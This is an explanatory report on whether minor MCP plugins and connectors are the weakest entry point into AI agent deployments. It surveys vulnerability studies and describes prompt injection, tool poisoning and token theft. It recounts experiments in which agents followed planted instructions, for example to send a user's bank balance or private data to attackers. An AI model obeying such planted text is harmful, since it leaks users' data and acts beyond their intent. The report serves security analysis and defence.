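# Minor plugins and connectors as a way into AI agent deployments

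## Agents, integrations and the claim to be tested

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to complete a task in several steps. Most of the tools belong to other software, such as a mailbox, a calendar, a code repository or a payments system. An integration links the agent to that software. Vendors use many names for integrations, including plugin, connector, skill, extension and tool server. People depend on some integrations for their work, but a minor integration is one its owner would hardly miss, such as a weather tool or the chat widget on a shop's website.

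An agent that fetches weather forecasts can often read the user's mail too. Some security researchers therefore worry that an attacker who could not break into the mail system could reach the mail through the weather tool. In *Trivial Trojans*, Croce and South (2025) used a weather tool to obtain a bank balance, and argued that integrations that look trustworthy individually can open unexpected routes when a user combines them. A stronger version of the claim is that minor integrations are the weakest point of entry to everything the agent can reach.

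There are a great many such links. Most of the discussion concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that agents use to find and call outside tools. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced it in November 2024. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts monthly downloads of the MCP developer kits above 400 million, four times the figure at the start of the year. The project maintainers' release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) gives a figure of close to half a billion for the main kits. Automated build systems probably account for a large share of those downloads, so neither figure measures the number of users.

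### One question about the weather

Suppose a user asks an agent with weather, mail and calendar integrations whether to pack a raincoat for Thursday's trip. The Model Context Protocol's *Understanding MCP servers* uses much the same set of integrations in its worked example, a holiday in Barcelona.

Before the user types anything, the application in which the agent runs asks each tool server (a program that offers tools to an agent) for a list of its tools. Each entry has a name, a specification of the inputs and a description in ordinary language. The sample entry in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) is a tool named get_weather, with the description "Get current weather information for a location" and one input, a city name or zip code. The application then merges the lists from all its servers into a single registry for the model, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture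 overview*. The descriptions of mail, calendar and weather tools therefore usually appear together in the context, which is all the text the model has available at one time, though applications with many servers can load descriptions only as they need them.

The application then adds the user's question to the rest of the prompt and sends it all to the model. The model outputs either an answer or a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and the inputs for it. Here the first call would probably go to the calendar, because the user did not name the destination. The model has no connection of its own to the calendar, so the application picks the call out of the model's output, passes it to the right server and waits for the result. The application then appends the call to the prompt and runs the model again, as InfoQ (2026) describes for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. It also appends the result,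 so on this second pass the context holds a calendar entry for Lisbon, and the model generates a call to the weather tool with "Lisbon" as its input. The tool returns a line of text with a temperature and a chance of rain. On the third pass the model generates a reply for the user, and the turn ends.

Engineers call this cycle the agent loop. A short question may take two or three rounds, but OpenAI mentions hundreds of tool calls for longer jobs. OpenAI explains in the same account that each new user message goes to the model with the earlier messages and tool calls. If the user next asks for a reply to a colleague's email, the weather tool's output will normally still be in the context while the model drafts the reply.

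An integration can therefore give the model text in two ways. The model receives the integration's tool descriptions first, possibly before anyone has used the tool, and its results after each call. Some of that text comes from the integration's developer, but some comes from other people. A stranger who sends a meeting invitation, for instance, writes part of what the calendar tool will return. This allows planted instructions, which the research literature also calls indirect prompt injection. Planted instructions are text hidden in content an agent reads and written to make the agent act for an attacker. For example, an invitation's notes field might direct the agent to forward the user's mail to an outside address. This can work because instructions and data reach the model in the same form. In a March 2026 post on tool annotations, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers wrote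 that language models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from ones an attacker has embedded in a web page, an email or a calendar event.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call, and that applications ask for confirmation. But it doesn't require these measures, and it prescribes no particular interface. One MCP application may therefore ask before it sends an email, while another sends it without asking.

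### Host, client and server

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) exists to reduce the number of custom integrations between applications and tools. Schlapbach (2026), in *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol*, calculates that three applications and three tools need nine custom integrations if developers write each pair separately, but only six connections if all of them use one standard. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, describe how MCP came about. Developers first wrote one-off code for each link. Model vendors then offered plugin systems, such as OpenAI's, that worked only with their own models. MCP followed as an open standard that any vendor could adopt.

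The protocol has three roles. The host is the application the user sees, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. It runs the agent loop, keeps the conversation and enforces any consent rules. The host contains one client for each server, and each client carries messages between the host and its server. A server is the program at the other end of a client's connection, and it can run on the user's machine or someone else's.

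The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) includes the design principle that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. The full history stays with the host. In the Lisbon example, the weather server receives only the word "Lisbon" and has no direct access to the calendar or the mailbox.

There is no comparable barrier for text that a server returns. The weather server's output enters the same context from which the model generates its next mail call. Croce and South note that the weather server in their set-up cannot query the bank's server but can instruct the model to do so. In their March post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers similarly treat risk as a property of the session rather than of any single server, because users routinely combine tools from several servers.

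An integration's authority is what its own code and access tokens allow it to do directly. Its influence is what it can get the agent to do with other tools by putting text in the agent's context. The weather server has almost no authority, but its influence could, in principle, extend to every tool the agent has.

### Who runs the code and who holds the key

An access token lets a program act on a user's account without the password. The calendar integration can use one to look up Thursday's entry. Each token has a scope, the list of actions and data it permits. A calendar token might allow reading entries but not deleting them. Security engineers try to keep scopes narrow, following the principle of least privilege, which gives each part of a system only the access its task needs.

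Where a token is stored depends on where the server runs. For servers on the internet, the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) has the client obtain the token and attach it to every request. The server must check that the token was meant for it and must not pass on tokens that belong to other services. A server that connects to another company's product, such as a large mail provider's, therefore needs a second token for that product, which the server's operator stores. A server on the user's own machine takes its credentials from the "environment" under the same specification, in practice from settings on that machine. *MCP's Identity Crisis* (peteski22, 2025) showed this arrangement in the official servers of Grafana (monitoring), GitHub (code hosting) and Stripe (payments), each of which takes a token or secret key from the user's local configuration. Authorization is optional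 in MCP, and a weather server that relays public forecasts may need no token from the user.

None of these arrangements requires the token to enter the model's context. The model generates a request, for example to read Thursday's calendar, and other software supplies the token. This keeps the token away from the model, but someone who steers the model can still use the mail account without seeing its token.

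The industry's names for integrations are imprecise, and vendors change them. The table sorts the common kinds by the two properties that matter for security.

| Integration | What the user adds | Who runs the code | Who holds the access tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plugin | A package that extends one application, sometimes with skills or tool servers inside it | The application, or the plugin vendor's servers | The application or the vendor |
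| Skill | A folder of written instructions, often with scripts | The agent, wherever it runs | Usually no separate holder; scripts can use any keys within the agent's reach |
| Hosted connector | A link to a tool server on the internet | The connector's operator | The application's provider, and often the operator as well for the account behind it |
| Local tool server | A program downloaded to the user's machine | The user's machine | The settings on that machine |

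A local tool server is ordinary downloaded software. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that it runs with the same privileges as the client, so without a sandbox (a confined space for running a program) its code can do anything on the machine that the client application can do. Many people miss this because of the word "server". Someone who adds a local weather server has installed a program and must trust its developer.

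A hosted connector installs nothing on the user's machine, but the user gives up some control over later changes. The operator can change the tool descriptions at any time, as Schneider points out in *Why MCP security is different*, whereas a change to a local server comes as an update that somebody has to install, though Schneider adds that few people inspect it. Hosted connectors also spread differently inside companies. With Anthropic's managed sign-in, an administrator authorizes a connector once and employees get access at their first login, so many of the people whose accounts it touches will never have chosen it.

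Skills fit the scheme least well. A skill's written part consists of instructions that the user wants the agent to follow, so it works only by influencing the agent, while its scripts are ordinary code.

### The argument

Set out in steps, the claim about minor integrations runs as follows.

1. Minor integrations are less well guarded than important systems.
2. Whoever gains one can act through the agent or through stored access tokens.
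3. What an attacker can reach that way is worth far more than the integration.
4. Other ways in are harder.

Therefore minor integrations are the weakest way in.

If true, the first three premises establish only that minor integrations are a way in and worth an attacker's effort. The claim that they are the "weakest" depends on the fourth premise, which compares them with everything else an attacker might try, such as stolen passwords, deceptive emails to staff and unpatched servers. The first premise is also a comparison, and its truth may depend on whether "guarded" refers to checks before installation or to monitoring afterwards.

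The third premise relies on lateral movement, the security term for an attacker moving from the first system they enter to more valuable ones. An attacker might move from the weather tool to the mailbox, then use a password-reset message there to get into the user's bank account. How far they can go depends on what else the user has connected, so an agent with only a weather tool gives them very little to move on to.

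The second premise can hold by three routes, and they need separate evidence because they depend on different failures.

In the *planted text* route, the attacker puts instructions in a tool description or tool result, and the model carries them out with the agent's other tools. The attacker doesn't need to control the integration, because a legitimate calendar tool will deliver a malicious invitation. This route works only if the model follows the instructions and no later safeguard, such as a confirmation prompt that someone reads, stops the resulting call.

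In a *malicious code* attack, the integration's own program does the harm. This is often a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or a supplier they already trust. For example, an attacker might take over a weather tool's publishing account and send a malicious update to everyone who has the tool installed. Gaire and colleagues list tampered installers and rogue updates among the threats to MCP users. The model's judgment hardly matters here, because a local program can act as soon as it starts, even if the agent never calls one of its tools.

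An attacker can steal access tokens from wherever the integration or its operator stores them and use them directly with the mail service, file store or customer database, without needing the agent or the user's machine. The Model Context Protocol security guidance gives an example in which a server lists every scope it offers and the client requests them all at the outset. An attacker who obtains the resulting token can reach data unrelated to the tool it came from. The attacker's access is limited by the token's scope, its expiry date and how soon somebody notices the theft and revokes the token.

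## What makes an integration minor, and whether minor ones are less guarded

Someone who calls an integration trivial may mean that its owner would lose little if it stopped working, that it can do very little by itself, or that it could do little harm through the agent. This report calls these low importance, low authority and low influence. A minor integration is one of low importance, and it can have any level of authority or influence.

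| Integration | Importance | Authority | Influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weather tool with no access token | Low | Almost none if someone else hosts it; the user's files if it runs on the user's machine | Potentially all the agent's other tools |
| Website chat widget with access to customer records | Low | The customer records | None, unless an agent reads the chats |
| AI office assistant on trial, with full mailbox access | Low | All the user's mail | Any agent that reads what the assistant writes |
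| A company's official administration server | High | Changes to accounts, data and settings | Potentially all the agent's other tools |

The weather tool is trivial in the everyday sense only if it runs on another machine. If a copy is downloaded and run locally, its lack of a token is weak evidence of how much authority it has.

The chat widget is almost the reverse of a hosted weather tool. It may have no influence, because customers and staff can use it without an agent, but a thief who takes its token can directly access the customer records. The office assistant can keep its authority after it stops being important to the user, who may lose interest after a week while the mailbox token keeps working until it expires or someone revokes it. Drift and Context.ai, whose stolen tokens led to breaches, were integrations of these two kinds.

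Nobody would call the administration server trivial, and it has the most authority of the four. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, point out that GitHub's official server offers more than 90 tools, some of which delete files, and that the official server for the data warehouse Snowflake accepts any database query. (The three work at Vanta, MintMCP and Darktrace, which sell security or compliance products.)

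Premise 1 depends on an integration's importance and is plausible because people guard what they would miss. Premise 3 is about what an attacker can reach, which depends on the integration's authority and influence. The argument about minor integrations needs both, and an integration satisfies them most easily when nobody cares about it but it can do a great deal, like the widget or the assistant.

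It is hard to say how common that combination is. The best proxy for importance is popularity on GitHub, where users can star projects they like or want to find again. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, searched the code of 2,562 servers for calls to files, memory, the network and the operating system. They concluded that less popular servers often contain disproportionately risky operations, because servers with at most ten stars accounted for 1,837 calls, far more than any other group. But the group totals add up to exactly 2,562, the number of servers searched, so they are almost certainly counts of servers rather than calls. If so, operating-system calls appear in 45% of the servers with at most ten stars and in 91% of those with 1,001 to 10,000 stars (43 of 47). Popular servers would then tend to have more authority over the machine they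 run on. Still, 834 of the least popular servers make such calls, so obscure and powerful servers are not rare.

### Review before installation

Connecting two business systems used to be a job for engineers, who read the specifications and considered the security before writing the link. MCP lets end users do it themselves. Errico and colleagues suggest that a user who adds a local Slack server may think of it as "connecting my agent to Slack", although the server is a stranger's program running with the user's credentials. When they wrote, Slack had no official server, but two unofficial packages with official-looking names were available.

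Servers get little vetting before they appear in the directories where people find them. According to Errico and colleagues, publishers on the official MCP registry only have to prove that they control a code repository or a web domain, with no code review or malware scan required.

*Beyond the Protocol* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular marketplaces, Smithery.ai, MCP.so and Glama. The researchers submitted a weather server whose code called a disguised function with a misspelled name. The function was harmless, but the accompanying documentation described the server as simulating malicious behavior. All three marketplaces listed it, and Glama labeled it safe to use. Because the server contained no harmful code for a scanner to find, the experiment is a weak test of scanning. It is better evidence that nobody acted on the documentation. The marketplaces link to code on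 GitHub rather than hosting it, and they may have tightened their checks since mid-2025.

The same team then asked 20 people, most of them researchers, developers or students, to choose servers for a travel-planning agent from a mock marketplace. Four of the 13 servers were malicious, including a weather service that stole users' keys. Fifteen participants (75%) picked at least one of the four. Someone choosing three servers at random, about the average number chosen, would do so 71% of the time, so the participants were roughly as safe as if they had ignored the descriptions. In the next task, which is more telling, the researchers warned participants that four servers were malicious, but eight people identified none of them and only one found all four. That person, a developer with a security background, also admitted to approving everything by default after checking the first few requests.

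Review at installation also goes out of date quickly. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined the whole official registry as it stood in August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51% had changed their description, packages or network address between versions. Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days. In 370 cases the server's address moved to a different host while its registry name stayed the same. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a user's client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so a user can't check there whether a tool's description has changed.

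Companies can be stricter than individuals. *The Custody Envelope Threshold*, a 2026 study of how institutions admit outside software, describes Docker's catalog of verified servers and Cloudflare's portals, where an administrator decides which tools employees see. It also predicts that closely scrutinized institutions will stop letting people install high-authority servers freely. Such a rule should cover the office assistant with full mailbox access, but it would probably allow the hosted weather tool because it restricts servers based on their authority, not their influence.

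### Flaws in the servers themselves

Even an honest developer can leave a server open to attack. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, October 2026) is the most thorough recent test for this. It uses fuzzing, in which a program automatically feeds another program large numbers of odd or hostile inputs. Ordinary fuzzers look for crashes, but a tool that should read files from only one folder doesn't crash when it opens a file elsewhere. ToFu therefore tests whether a tool behaves as its own description says it should. A language model reads the description and selects from 74 prepared checks, and those checks then determine whether the tool has violated it.

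The researchers began with 13,875 records of servers and kept projects that had at least ten stars and were still open to changes. Only 273 of these ran properly in the test environment. These servers had 3,405 tools, though the researchers could not exercise every one. ToFu reported 508 possible bugs. The team reviewed these manually, rejected 103 and merged 152 duplicates, which left 253 verified bugs affecting 343 tools on 118 servers (43% of those tested).

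The bugs vary considerably in seriousness. In 115 cases the tool repeated text from its input without making it safe for the program that displays it, and in 58 an input could forge log entries. These two kinds make up about two thirds of the total and usually do limited damage by themselves. The 64 cases in which a tool could reach files outside its permitted folder are more worrying, as are three in which an input could run operating-system commands. During testing, one server did delete files outside its workspace, and another started processes without limit.

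Two features of the study limit what it can show about minor integrations. Ananto and colleagues assumed that a hostile input had already reached the tool, and did not test whether an attacker could get an agent to send it. The sample also over-represents servers that work without an account, because many servers that needed credentials failed to run. A server for Google's office software remained in the sample, but only one of its tools worked without a Google account. The results are therefore least informative about integrations with broad access tokens, such as the trial assistant.

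In July 2026 Padilla, an independent researcher, confirmed 640 servers already live on the internet, probed 414 of them and found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report (*Exposed by Design*, 2026). Of the servers probed, 91.8% lacked OAuth, the sign-in standard that MCP uses to issue access tokens. That may be reasonable for a server that relays public weather forecasts, but it is much harder to defend for the 687 tools Padilla found that offered system command execution without access controls. Between the last two rounds of measurement, three days apart, 41.6% of the confirmed servers disappeared. Padilla takes this as a sign that developers put servers online as quickly as they would a weekend project. It is some evidence that people take little care over servers they regard as disposable, though developers and users may disagree about which servers are disposable.

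Another weakness is the way servers store keys. Oliveira and Fiser analyzed the code and documentation of 19,402 servers for the security company Trend Micro. In *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*, they report that 48% recommended keeping credentials in a ".env" file, a plain text file of settings. The usual alternative was another plain text file. Either file can hold the keys to several services, and a program that can read it gets them all. The 48% figure describes what developers recommend, not how many keys have leaked, and Trend Micro sells products that look for exposed keys. Still, storing keys this way means that a minor server can expose more than its own small permissions. For example, a downloaded weather tool that needs no key may be able to read the file where the user keeps a database key.

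Published rates of flawed servers vary widely. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of 1,899 open-source servers. *Island flags security concerns in nearly half of MCP servers* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a scan by the security vendor Island produced findings for 49% of 33,563 server builds, though none of the findings were confirmed vulnerabilities. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* describes an AI agent that flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities in a first pass over about 19,000 repositories.

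Much of this spread probably comes from the scanners. Kraishan checked 294 of his own scanner's findings by hand and judged 56% to be real. For command injection, a serious flaw in which an input runs as a command, the figure was only 17%. After he corrected for false alarms, the share of servers with a high-severity problem fell from 11.1% to about 7.6%. Scanners also flag different servers. When Ananto and colleagues had a language model audit the same 273 servers, it flagged 119, nearly the same number as ToFu, but only 71 were on both lists. They also cite *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) as finding wide disagreement among scanners. A higher rate in a survey of obscure servers than in a survey of famous ones therefore doesn't by itself show that obscurity is the cause.

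### Official servers have flaws too

Official servers for databases and cloud services have plenty of security problems too, though they should be much better guarded if neglect is what makes minor integrations weak. The security company Akamai used an AI-supported tool to review about 300 official servers and reported vulnerabilities in those for three widely used database products: Apache Doris, Apache Pinot and Alibaba's RDS.

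The Pinot flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. In the affected versions, anyone who could reach the server over the network could query the database without signing in. The Doris server checked queries but left one input unchecked, so an attacker with access to a connected client could run their own commands on the database. Alibaba's server could reveal the names and structure of database tables to strangers. Apache fixed the Doris flaw and Pinot's developers added a sign-in option, but Alibaba declined to change its server. Akamai calls the three representative of a broader problem but gives no overall rate, so its review can't show that official servers are as bad as the rest.

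Even a developer tool from Anthropic, the protocol's creator, has had a critical flaw. According to *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the flaw in the official MCP Inspector let remote attackers run code. The paper is mainly a survey of threats and defenses and doesn't estimate how common such flaws are. But its diagnosis applies to both official and unofficial servers, since both often pass model-generated inputs to powerful functions without adequate checks.

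This objection is strong, but it doesn't refute premise 1. The premise compares minor integrations with important systems, such as a company's mail service or database, and both minor and major integrations may be weaker than the systems behind them. The objection does undermine the explanation. If tool servers in general are poorly guarded, the word "minor" adds little, and an attacker who wants a company's database might do better to look for a flaw in the database's own official server than to start from the weather tool.

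### What a comparison by importance would need

None of these surveys sorts integrations by how much their owners depend on them. The closest is Kraishan's analysis of 14,353 servers by GitHub stars. The number of stars had no measurable correlation with the number of findings. However, 7.5% of the most-starred tenth of servers had a high-severity finding, against 11.1% of all servers. With the age and size of the code held constant, the odds of a high-severity finding were about one-fifth as high for a server with 1,000 stars as for one with none. Popular servers are usually bigger, and bigger servers have more findings, which cancels much of this advantage.

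Kraishan concludes that popularity is a poor guide to safety, and the title of TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You*, from Trend Micro's researchers, makes the same point. That seems like sound advice for someone choosing a server. But the adjusted figure modestly supports premise 1, since it suggests that obscure code is worse than popular code of the same size. Kraishan also reports that high-severity findings peak in the second-lowest tenth of servers by stars, and suggests that these servers are visible enough to attract users but not reviewers. That can't be the reason, because about half of all the servers have no stars, including all those in the bottom four tenths.

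If minor integrations are less guarded, neglect would be the obvious reason. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found that 21.9% of servers had received no update for more than a year. But Kraishan found no reliable difference in high-severity findings between servers updated in the past 180 days and the rest.

Stars are a poor measure of importance. A company may be unable to pay its staff without an in-house payroll server that has no stars, while a server with thousands of stars may be only a small convenience to each user. Lists of disclosed flaws are no better, because they depend on where researchers have looked. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) collected 24 validated flaws, 21 of them rated high or critical, but notes that the sample is small and limited to what people chose to disclose.

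A proper comparison would have to start with integrations in use rather than code repositories. Researchers could ask each owner what would happen if the integration disappeared, and record the answer before anyone looked for flaws. They would then need to compare minor and important integrations with similar authority; otherwise, the comparison would only show that powerful software has more ways to go wrong. They would also have to run the same test on every server, using working test accounts for those that need a login, and check a sample of the results by hand.

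How well an integration is guarded also depends on more than flaws in its code. The study would need to establish who approved each integration, whether anyone still uses it, how long its tokens last and how quickly somebody would notice misuse. Large companies may already have some of these data. For example, Cloudflare's portal logs record which employee called which tool on which server, according to *The Custody Envelope Threshold*. A company could at least use such logs to find connectors that nobody has used for months, then check which still hold a valid token.

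## How one integration can steer an agent's other tools

An attacker can use a poorly guarded weather server to endanger the mailbox of an agent connected to both. The attacker plants instructions in a forecast, which enters the same context as text from the mailbox. The attack works when the model treats those instructions as a request.

Models do this because developers train them to follow written instructions. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, traces the weakness to everything being joined into one sequence of tokens (the word fragments a model processes). Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the database never reads the text as a command. Language models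 don't have separate channels for the two. Applications label text as coming from the user or from a tool, and developers train models to take account of the labels. But the labels are also text, and no other software makes the model act on them.

A complete separation would make agents less useful. A user may ask an agent to follow the set-up steps in a downloaded manual, or to do whatever a manager's latest email asks. In these cases, the user wants the agent to carry out the instructions in the tool result. The model has to distinguish instructions the user would endorse from those an attacker has written to resemble them.

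### The confused deputy

Security engineers described a similar failure long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into executable form, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare's staff had given the compiler permission to write to a protected folder so that it could record usage statistics there. The same folder held the company's billing records. When a customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote the records.

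Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the staff who installed it, and no way to specify to the operating system which one a particular request relied on. Hardy prefers to solve this with capabilities, each of which is a single object that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. Customers would give the compiler a capability for their own output file, but could not give it one for the billing file because they would not have one.

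An agent with weather and mail integrations resembles the compiler in an important way. The weather server can't read the mail, but it can supply text that leads the agent to read it. The mail server then receives a valid request with a valid token and has no means of telling whose idea it was. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) applies Hardy's story to agents and recommends capabilities as the remedy. (Semgrep sells security tools.)

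The comparison is weaker in other respects. At Tymshare, the compiler's user misdirected it, and the company bore the loss. With an agent, the user is usually the victim, and the misleading text comes from a third party the user may never have heard of.

A more serious difference is that the compiler did what its programmers designed it to do with a file name. They knew which authority each write should use and lacked only a way to express it. When a model follows planted instructions, it gets the purpose itself wrong, which a better way of declaring purposes wouldn't fix. Capabilities could still limit the damage, since an agent answering only a weather question needs no capability for the mailbox. They would help much less if the user had asked for a reply to an email, because the agent would then need to read and send mail.

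The compiler would also have made the same mistake every time, whereas a model may follow planted instructions on one run and ignore them on the next. Assessing the danger therefore requires measuring how often the model follows them.

### The weather server and the bank account

Croce and South built the weather server in their July 2025 experiment by adding fewer than 25 lines of code to an example from the official MCP documentation. The added code gave the server a tool for sending data to an outside web address and a prompt template, which is ready-made text that a user can call up. The template presented the user's bank balance as relevant to weather advice, on the grounds that someone short of money might prefer public transport to a taxi. The set-up took less than two hours and cost nothing.

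They loaded the server into Claude Desktop alongside another server connected to one author's real account at Monzo, a British bank. That author then asked for a forecast using the template. The agent found the bank server's balance tool, called it and passed the result to the weather server's sending tool. The outside address received the balance of £1,469.36, the user's location and the time, while the user saw ordinary weather information.

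The experiment shows that this route exists and is easy to program. The attack didn't rely on a flaw in the bank's server, and nobody stole its token.

Croce and South's demonstration offers little evidence of how often such an attack would succeed, because they report one run, with an author as the user. Claude Desktop asked for approval before every tool call, including the one that transferred the balance, and they assumed that the user would agree. Some users would, like the developer in Song and colleagues' study who approved requests by default. But Croce and South did not test whether anyone unaware of the attack would approve those calls.

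The prompt template also made the attack easier. The user called it up deliberately, so the model had more reason to treat it as the user's wishes than it would a stray sentence in a weather report. The weather server ran on the author's own machine, so the attacker could also have used malicious code in the server and may not have needed the agent at all.

Croce and South acknowledge some of these limits. The victim must already have connected something valuable, and Monzo's authorization lapses after 30 hours, so the attacker has little time. They see the practical danger as confined to targeted attacks on people with valuable integrations and little security awareness.

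### Does each new integration multiply the danger?

Croce and South also write that each new server "exponentially expands the attack surface" (the places where an attacker could try to get in or do harm), but this is true only if you count in an unhelpful way.

The weather tool steering the mailbox is a different danger from the mailbox steering the weather tool, so it makes sense to count ordered pairs of integrations. An agent with *n* integrations has *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs, which gives 20 for 5 integrations and 90 for 10. The *n*th integration adds 2(*n* − 1) pairs, so the tenth adds 18. The number of pairs grows quadratically, so doubling the number of integrations roughly quadruples the number of pairs. The number of possible combinations of two or more integrations, 2ⁿ − *n* − 1, grows exponentially.

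| Integrations | Ordered pairs | Combinations of two or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 20 | 26 |
| 10 | 90 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 380 | 1,048,555 |

Hardly any of those million combinations would matter to an attacker. Someone who controls the weather tool in an agent with ten integrations can target the other nine, and an eleventh integration would add one more target.

Even the pair count is too high for most purposes, because many pairs are harmless. Suppose that four of the ten integrations return text written by strangers and three of the others hold something worth stealing. Then only 12 pairs matter. If the user also distrusts the integrations' developers, all of whom write tool descriptions, each of the three valuable integrations is exposed to the nine others, which makes 27 pairs. Adding a unit converter that returns only numbers would leave the first count at 12 but raise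 the second to 30. The number of integrations matters less than what each one can bring into the context and what it can reach.

### Three capabilities, usually on different servers

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, studied an attacker who controls no integration. The attacker plants instructions in a web page, social media post or email and waits for someone's agent to fetch them. Zhao and colleagues think this is more realistic than assuming a malicious server, because the victim doesn't have to install anything. They blame MCP for not separating retrieved text from the model's choice of its next tool call, and for not holding tools to least privilege.

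The attack needs a tool that takes in outside text, a tool that collects private data and a tool that sends data out. Willison had already warned about this combination in June 2025, calling it the lethal trifecta. He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of data theft. The vendors fixed most of the flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route by which the data left. No vendor can do that for users who combine tools themselves, and Willison's main complaint about MCP is that it encourages them to combine tools this way.

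To find out how common the three capabilities are, Zhao and colleagues collected 1,360 servers, with 12,230 tools, from two public directories and a list on GitHub. A language model read the tool descriptions and marked 5,666 tools as possibly relevant, and three reviewers checked its work. The researchers then had an agent run these tools to see whether they did what their descriptions implied, such as reading a dummy secret or sending it elsewhere. The tests confirmed that 1,062 tools (8.7% of all those collected) had at least one of the capabilities: 487 could take in outside text, 406 could collect private data and 190 could send data out. These tools belonged to 370 servers, or 27.2% of the total.

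Zhao and colleagues call these tools "exploitable", which could mislead because the census counts useful abilities rather than flaws. A tool that reads a file when asked is working correctly. The census probably also misses many of the most valuable integrations, because about 30% of the servers needed hard-to-obtain accounts with outside services, and others needed software that was hard to set up.

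Only nine servers in the census had more than one of the three capabilities, and only two had all of them. Almost every server therefore depends on others to complete the attack, which supports the view that the risk comes from the whole set of integrations a user has connected. The true overlap is probably larger, because the census counted only tools that the researchers had confirmed could send arbitrary text. Willison points out that any tool able to make a web request can send stolen data out, even one meant to load an image.

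The capabilities also vary with what a server is for. Among communication and email servers, 37% could send data out, and among development and testing servers, 29% could collect private data. Of the 28 servers in the geospatial and transportation category, which includes conveniences such as maps, two could take in outside text and none had either of the other capabilities. Minor integrations of this kind might let an attacker in, but the agent would need other tools before the attacker could steal any data.

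### Ten chains of ordinary tools

Zhao and colleagues then tested the attack by assembling ten chains of three tools each, favoring popular servers, and running each chain ten times in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. They set Cursor to act without asking for approval. In each run, the user made a routine request that caused the agent to retrieve the attacker's text.

The paper emphasizes that nine of the ten chains delivered private data to the attacker at least once. Over all 100 runs, the attack worked 36 times. The best chain succeeded in eight of its ten runs. The worst, which combined tools for reading web pages, looking up work plans and naming music collections, never succeeded. Zhao and colleagues suspect that these jobs were too unrelated for the model to connect them naturally. If so, it is also harder to reach a bank account through a weather tool, and Croce and South's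 story about taxi fares was a way around that difficulty.

Eight of the ten chains started from a tool that retrieves web pages and two from a mail reader. These tools return whatever other people have written. A weather service, by contrast, normally returns temperatures and chances of rain, so a stranger has little opportunity to add anything. It is a good way to deliver planted instructions only if the attacker controls the service or has tampered with its data.

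A mailbox, however, can supply the whole trifecta by itself. It contains private messages, accepts text from anyone who knows the address, and can send mail out. One of the ten chains used only the tools of a single Microsoft 365 server and worked in three out of ten runs. A user who removed every minor integration but kept the mailbox would still be exposed.

The trifecta describes the conditions for data theft, but some attacks need only untrusted content and one powerful tool. For example, an agent can do harm by deleting files or paying an invoice on a stranger's instructions, without sending private data to anyone. Zhao and colleagues mention two such variants, in which planted text causes the agent to run commands or overwrite files, but they measured only data theft.

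How often the agent followed planted instructions depended heavily on the model. The researchers tested one chain on six models in up to five applications, with three styles of planted text and five runs of each combination. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the instructions in 53 of 75 runs and DeepSeek R1 in 45 of 60. GPT-4.1 followed them in 12 of 75 and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 11. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

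A score of zero in 75 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 4%, even if the runs were independent. The runs also used only three fixed versions of the planted text, whereas a determined attacker would revise it after each failure.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

Attackers can also plant instructions in a tool's description, which researchers call tool poisoning. MCPTox, a 2025 benchmark, was an early attempt to measure how models respond to this attack, using tools from real MCP servers. It is now mainly of historical interest because developers have replaced the models it tested.

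In *MCP Pitfall Lab*, Hao and Tan (2026) compared poisoned descriptions with other attack methods in simulated email, document and cryptocurrency tasks. They counted an attack as successful only if the record of tool calls, rather than the agent's own account, showed that the planted material had led to a leak or an unauthorized action. Across 2,579 runs with four models, the attacks succeeded 31.9% of the time. The rate was 22.6% for poisoned descriptions, 34.5% for malicious servers that steered the agent toward another tool and 38.7% for instructions hidden in images.

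These are high rates for 2026. But Hao and Tan built their scenarios around common mistakes by server developers, such as letting a tool send messages to any address, so the averages don't estimate the danger in ordinary use. The results still suggest that checking tool descriptions at installation would miss much of the problem, since attacks in what a server returned later were more effective in these tests.

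### How often newer models follow planted instructions

Much of the best recent evidence comes from system cards, the reports on testing that developers publish with a new model.

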